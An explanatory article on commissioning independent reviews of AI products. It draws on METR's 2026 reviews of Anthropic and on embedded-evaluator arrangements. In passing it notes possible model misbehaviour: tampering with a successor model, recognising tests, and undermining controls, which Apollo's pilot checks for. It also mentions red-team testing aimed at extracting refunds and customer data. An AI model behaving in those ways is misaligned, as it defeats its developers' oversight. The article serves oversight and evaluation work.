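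In a bug bounty, the company pays anyone who reports a real flaw. A $200 reward may persuade an honest customer to report something odd, but it won't persuade a thief who has found a trick worth $10,000 a day, the daily cap. Somebody also has to read every report, so a nine-person company should start by inviting only a dozen people.

**The supplier's documents** cost nothing and are easy to overlook. Under the amended AI Act, if a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The refund company has no such right, but it can still email the supplier to ask which attacks have worked against the model and in which languages its safeguards are weakest. If the supplier doesn't answer, the company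 should add both subjects to its list of assumptions.

A company can also use expected savings to estimate what a test is worth. If a tester has a one in five chance of finding a trick that would cost the company $10,000, the test is worth up to $2,000 for that reason alone. This calculation doesn't work well for injuries or leaked addresses. For those, the company should decide what it must know before release, then look for the cheapest person who can tell it.

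The refund company chooses a fraud analyst for a day, a penetration tester for three days and the call-centre supervisor for a morning.

### Burdens, certificates and marking one's own work

One objection to outside review is that it favours large companies. The refund company can manage four and a half days of outsiders' time, but it might not be able to afford a formal audit, which a rich competitor could easily afford. There may also be too few auditors. An earlier draft of SB 53 postponed its audit requirement until 2030, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this would give a young auditing industry time to grow. If every start-up had to hire an auditor now, some would get an inexperienced one who relied on a checklist.

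Another objection is that companies can buy a review for show. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A small company could create the same problem on its own by paying a tester to attack only its website and then advertising its agent as "independently tested".

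But a company that relies only on its own judgment has no independent check on its work. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* complains that the public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. Its author works for Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, so he has an interest in the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's members, who describe outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate", have an interest too.

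These objections don't apply equally to every company. The burden of a full audit is a good reason not to make the refund company pay for one, since it can cap its losses and correct most mistakes, but a weak reason to excuse the chatbot company, whose mistakes can harm users in ways that can't be undone. A company that can raise enough money to train a very large model can also afford to have someone test it.

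A founder can guard against buying a review for show by first listing the findings that would delay the release. The refund company would list any access to another customer's details and any way around the daily cap. If the founder can't name one, the money would be better spent on repairs. The company should also tell customers exactly what the outsider did, such as "a tester spent three days trying to get refunds and customer data out of version 14".

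## Working with outside reviewers and judging what they find

Suppose the founder of the mental-health chatbot company asks a clinical psychologist to check whether the chatbot is safe. The psychologist talks to it for an afternoon, finds it kind and sensible, and says it is. The founder has learned almost nothing, because they never agreed on what the psychologist would look for, what she would have access to, or what would count as a failure.

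### What to agree before the review

An outside reviewer needs a claim that she could show to be false. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, recommends this approach for the largest companies. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. For example, a chatbot company might claim that its software passes every mention of suicide to a trained person within two minutes. A psychologist could test this by sending such messages at three in the morning, and the claim would be false if even one took longer than two minutes to reach a trained person.

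She also has to finish while the company can still change something. The evaluator METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, when the model the report covered was already in use. A review that late can improve the next risk report, but it can't stop the release. The chatbot's makers should have the findings at least a month before launch.

An outside reviewer's fee shouldn't depend on the result. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any payment or reward tied to an evaluator's findings, as well as evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. A small company can pay a fixed fee, half of it in advance, and avoid hiring a psychologist who hopes to become its head of clinical care.

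The company and the reviewer then need to agree on who controls the text. A veto lets the company block the whole report, while a right to redact only lets it remove passages. The reviewer should have the right to tell readers that something is missing and whether her conclusion depends on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with such a statement, which says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

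Reviewers can also leak what a company shows them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. That attempt failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive. The chatbot company holds conversations about the worst moments of people's lives, so the psychologist should read them on the company's computers, with the names removed.

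### May 2026: a weak argument for a conclusion METR accepted

METR reviewed Anthropic three times between May and November 2026, with different amounts of access, so its reviews are the best public evidence of what outsiders can find.

The first concerned AI models automating research and development, which might speed up dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. In February, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6.

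METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was problematic. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic's summary also counted one employee's blank answer as a "no".

One blank answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose ten employees say that a model can't replace a researcher. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, up to 26% of all staff could still disagree. If one of the ten never answered, the limit rises to 28%, and that person may be the one who had doubts. The mistake also suggests that nobody compared the summary with the raw answers, which an outsider can do in minutes.

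METR also found that Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research but had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before reaching that point.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it probably would have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Its agreement relied on other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The review has two versions because Anthropic planned to correct its report. METR recommends reading the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

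The chatbot's founder should ask the psychologist for the same two verdicts, on whether the claim is true and whether the company's evidence supports it. If the psychologist finds that the claim is true but the evidence doesn't support it, the launch can probably go ahead, but the company has been lucky. Its next version could be dangerous, and the same weak evidence would look just as good. The founder should also keep the psychologist's first draft, because if staff fix every fault before she finishes, her final report will make their original work look better than it was.

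### October 2026: agreement that may not last

METR's second review covered misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

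Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This kind of agreement weakens as models become more capable, because it depends on the model being unable to get past the safeguards. Anthropic can't reuse METR's October verdict for a stronger model unless Anthropic's safeguards or evidence also improve.

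Even with this limited access, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples in the internal report that the public version left out. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It's reassuring that Anthropic didn't use its veto and let such a critical review appear unredacted. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it chose not to block, so they can't tell from published reviews how often companies use their vetoes.

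### November 2026: what more access changed

The third piece of work was much bigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

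METR tried to measure the speed-up that Anthropic's argument had overlooked in the spring. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team wasn't unanimous.

Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative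 than "less than two".

The evaluators also saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding the newer internal models makes that much harder to believe, and raises the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's combined benchmark score from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

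With access to more evidence, METR also had more to discount. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It doesn't mean the company improves its models 12 times faster, because an employee who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

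None of this produced a precise answer. METR's main analysis of the benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The new evidence affected METR's view of the August report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but it thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

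### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Readers can't see METR's evidence on bottlenecks, for example, which bears on whether the speed-up will continue.

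Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. His reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commerce if faster rivals would make AI more dangerous. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and readers can't tell the difference. METR observed that readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

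METR could at least tell readers what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was meant to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Otherwise, a reader would have assumed that METR had shown everything important and looked wherever it wanted.

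The assessment was also limited, partly by METR's choice, to records and interviews. METR's staff did not ask to try the unreleased models and were not given the chance.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough:

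- Some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using a model internally. A model could, for example, tamper with the one that will replace it.
- Many risks depend on the people and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.
- The model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo adds that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the answer. But other evidence supports its second reason. Testing a finished Claude model couldn't have revealed that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors.

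As a remedy, Apollo proposes embedding evaluators, which means giving outsiders much the same access as employees. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun doing this with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the information and report their conclusions.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up its veto and can redact only categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether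 it thinks a redaction is justified.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these arrangements, in which Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September.

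| Work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | The internal version of one report | Anthropic could veto or redact anything, and removed nothing |
| METR's November assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks, though Anthropic could refuse requests | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR's embedded team | Laptops, offices and internal tools for six people | No veto, and redactions only in agreed categories |
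| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within set limits | Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work |

As written, the new terms are clearly better than the old ones. Reviewers may not learn much more about the speed of Anthropic's research, because the company most wants to protect details of how it builds and trains its models. METR's next report will show how much difference the new terms make.

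More access also lets a reviewer support stronger claims. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four "AI assurance levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to stay reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's November assessment was far from that highest level because Anthropic could turn down METR's requests.

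A small company can embed an outside reviewer cheaply. A psychologist who spends every other Friday at the chatbot company would hear how staff handled the week's difficult conversations and would notice if only one person worked the night shift. She wouldn't learn either from test conversations.

### Can an invited guest be independent?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison and answers the title's question with "No."

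Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

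Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. It received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

METR's record is the best evidence that outside reviewers can criticize the companies they review. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October. In November it complained about the redactions and noted that such criticism could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

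This is good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic. It's weaker evidence that METR would tell the public a model was too dangerous to use, because METR agreed all three times that the risk was low. METR may well have been right each time, but nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator and its host disagree about the overall conclusion.

A reviewer with fewer friends at the company may have a larger financial interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That seems to break the condition about other significant business in the open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published on the day of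 the announcement. Anthropic says the money should come from a shared fund or governments, but that neither source exists yet.

Every available evaluator has some tie, so it makes sense to use several whose ties differ. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends this and also wants companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements. The chatbot company could pair its psychologist with a crisis-line nurse who has never met the founder.

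Gyges next objects that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. This matters a lot if METR's job is to watch everything, since even Anthropic relied on AI models to search its own records for one kind of incident. But a small team can still check a particular claim, as METR did in November with about 27 person-weeks of work. An evaluator's silence on other subjects is therefore no evidence about them.

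Finally, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The right to publish helps, because METR can tell the public if Anthropic shuts it out. But publicity protects people only if somebody with power over the company reacts. Gyges wants the evaluator to have legally enforceable powers, and this objection is the hardest to answer without a law. A small company can partly address it by contract. The chatbot company could promise the psychologist access until a fixed date and agree that, if it breaks that promise, she can tell the clinics that recommend the chatbot.

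The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about badly designed assessments applies even when the reviewer is honest and independent. If the psychologist reviews only how the chatbot handles anxiety, a clinic may assume she also checked how it responds to suicidal users. METR's October review avoids this problem by stating in its first lines that its authors saw only Anthropic's report.

### When the reviewer shares the company's mistake

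Outside reviewers often get their basic facts from the company, so they can adopt its false assumptions. The company can also adopt theirs, or both can make the same mistake. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built its cybersecurity exercises noticed that the exercises had an open internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four of the resulting break-ins to that one firm's exercises. A second firm might have missed the connection too, but it would have had a separate chance to notice it.

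The chatbot company could easily cause a similar failure. If it tells the psychologist that software passes every mention of suicide to a trained person, she may skip those conversations and spend her time on the rest. The company should instead ask her to test that claim, and to list everything she took on trust so that someone else can check it.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer sometimes reveals a mistake before the review starts, as it did when Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR. If the chatbot company gathers a month of handover records for the psychologist, it may discover that it has none for Sundays.

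### A one-page brief

The chatbot company could give its reviewer the following brief. All the details are invented.

| Heading | What the brief says |
|---|---|
| Claims to test | In version 8, the software passes every mention of suicide to a trained person within two minutes, at any hour. The chatbot never encourages a user to starve or hurt herself. Please try to prove us wrong. |
| Outside this review | Privacy, and whether the chatbot relieves anxiety. Your report should say that you didn't examine these. |
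| Reviewer | A clinical psychologist who has treated suicidal patients and people with eating disorders. You own no shares in the company and do no other work for it. |
| Timing | Six working days, ending on 20 February. We plan to launch on 30 March. |
| Access | Test accounts on the live system, the prompt, the words that trigger a handover, last month's handover records, and 300 test conversations without our marks. You can speak to any employee alone. |
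| What we haven't checked | Slang, spelling mistakes, Spanish, and public holidays. |
| Users' data | You read real conversations in our office, with the names removed. |
| Fee | A fixed sum, half now and half when you deliver the report, whatever it says. |
| Urgent findings | Phone the head of care, who can switch the chatbot off. |
| What would delay the launch | One missed mention of suicide, or one reply that encourages self-harm. |
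| Publication | You can publish 30 days after delivery. We can remove only users' data, passwords and instructions for getting round a safeguard. You can say what kind of thing we removed and whether it affects your conclusion. |

The psychologist's six days are much better spent trying to refute these claims than trying to certify them. If she sends 60 messages that mention suicide and all of them reach a person, the company could still be missing 25 of the 500 users who mention it each month. But if "I want to unalive myself" doesn't trigger a handover, that one message refutes the claim and justifies her fee.

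The company should answer each finding in writing, fix what it can, and have the psychologist repeat the tests that failed. If it disagrees with her, it should add its reasons to the report without changing what she wrote.

### Signs of a worthless report

A founder who receives a favourable report, or a clinic that reads one, should be suspicious in any of these cases:

- Nobody can tell which version the reviewer tested, or on what dates.
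- The reviewer writes "we found no significant concerns" but doesn't describe what she tried.
- All her evidence is the company's own description of its product.
- She doesn't mention anything that she couldn't see or didn't have time to check.
- The company has removed passages without marking the gaps.
- The company publishes a summary and keeps the full report to itself.
- No result could have delayed the release, because the company had already launched or had never decided what would count as a failure.

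METR's November assessment does well on this list despite its heavy redactions, because readers know what METR examined, where the gaps are and who made them. A report that finds no faults can also be valuable. If the psychologist lists 60 messages, the hour she sent each one and how long a person took to answer, the clinic learns how quickly people responded at those hours.

The company can also test the reviewer. It puts five faults it has already fixed back into a copy of the chatbot that no real user can reach, and doesn't tell her which ones they are. If she finds four of them and nothing else, that is fairly reassuring. If she finds only one, the company should assume she missed most of the real faults too, and look for another reviewer before it launches.
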